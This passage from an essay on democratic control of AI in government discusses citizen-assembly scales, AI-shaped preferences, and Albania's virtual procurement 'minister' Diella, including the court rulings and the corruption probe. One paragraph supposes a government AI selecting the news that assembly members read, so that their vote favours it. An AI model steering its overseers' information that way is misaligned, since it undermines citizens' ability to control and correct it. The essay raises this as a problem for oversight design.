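| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Citizens decide what should trigger an assembly |

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, and the scale gives a state a public way to settle this. The scale also shows how a despot could imitate democracy. Up to level 3, the authority chooses which questions to put to the public, so Viktor could hold binding votes on the design of park benches and never ask about arrests. Citizens would control the agenda only at level 5, and only in areas where the scale had been applied.

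A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a state may bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are poorly informed, don't represent the population or can be manipulated. They therefore assess the quality of the process separately from its power. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that a national assembly decide the broad purposes for which AI is acceptable, and that other assemblies cover areas such as policing and social care. Members would question experts and set binding limits, but would not choose accuracy measures or training data. Judging by assemblies on other technical subjects, ordinary people can fill this role, provided that the experts don't direct the debate.

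*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Knight Institute, raises a problem for every level of the scale. AI systems help to shape what people want, so the preferences that are supposed to control AI may be partly its product. If the government's AI selected the news that members of an assembly read, their vote in the AI's favour would be weak evidence of control. Like a leader who wants to know whether her aims are her own, the assembly would need sources of information that the AI does not choose.

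### Albania's AI minister

Albania already has an AI system, Diella, that it calls a minister. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government then gave it the rank of minister and presented it as a way to fight corruption in government purchasing.

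The appointment was based on two presidential decrees of September 2025, one appointing the prime minister, Edi Rama, and the other his cabinet. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts that concerned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. It held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to its statement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

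The full reasoning followed a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a computer program without legal capacity, used to process data in procurement. In law it is neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

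The opposition lost the case, but the decision left the AI minister with no powers of its own. The court said the decrees had legal effect only on the prime minister. It didn't rule on how much procurement work the government may hand to software, because it found it had no jurisdiction to review the decrees in the way the opposition had asked.

The system that Diella is supposed to work in did not yet exist in November 2026. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government publication, quotes Rama as saying work on it was ready to begin. Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet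 publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

Formally, Albania's arrangement is much closer to ordinary decision support than to government by AI. The court's reasoning helps with the answerability half of the tracing condition, because it rules out the excuse that a virtual minister was responsible, but it doesn't ensure that Rama or anyone else understands what the software will do. The title of minister may make matters slightly worse if it leads citizens to complain to a program that parliament can't usefully question or dismiss.

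Nobody can test the planned system for tracking yet, but the plan shows where to look. Suppose a city wants 50 buses, and the software drafts a specification that requires doors 130 centimetres wide. If only one manufacturer makes such doors, the official who awards the contract is free to choose but has only one valid bid. A tester could change the city's needs and the manufacturer's door width separately, and see which change alters the specification.

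Corruption makes it especially important to ask whose reasons the software tracks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that built Diella is under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven and is not evidence of a fault in the software. But even software that cannot be bribed could apply a specification that a dishonest official wrote to favor a friend. To prevent that, the government would have to record who set each requirement and let someone outside the agency check the reasons for it.
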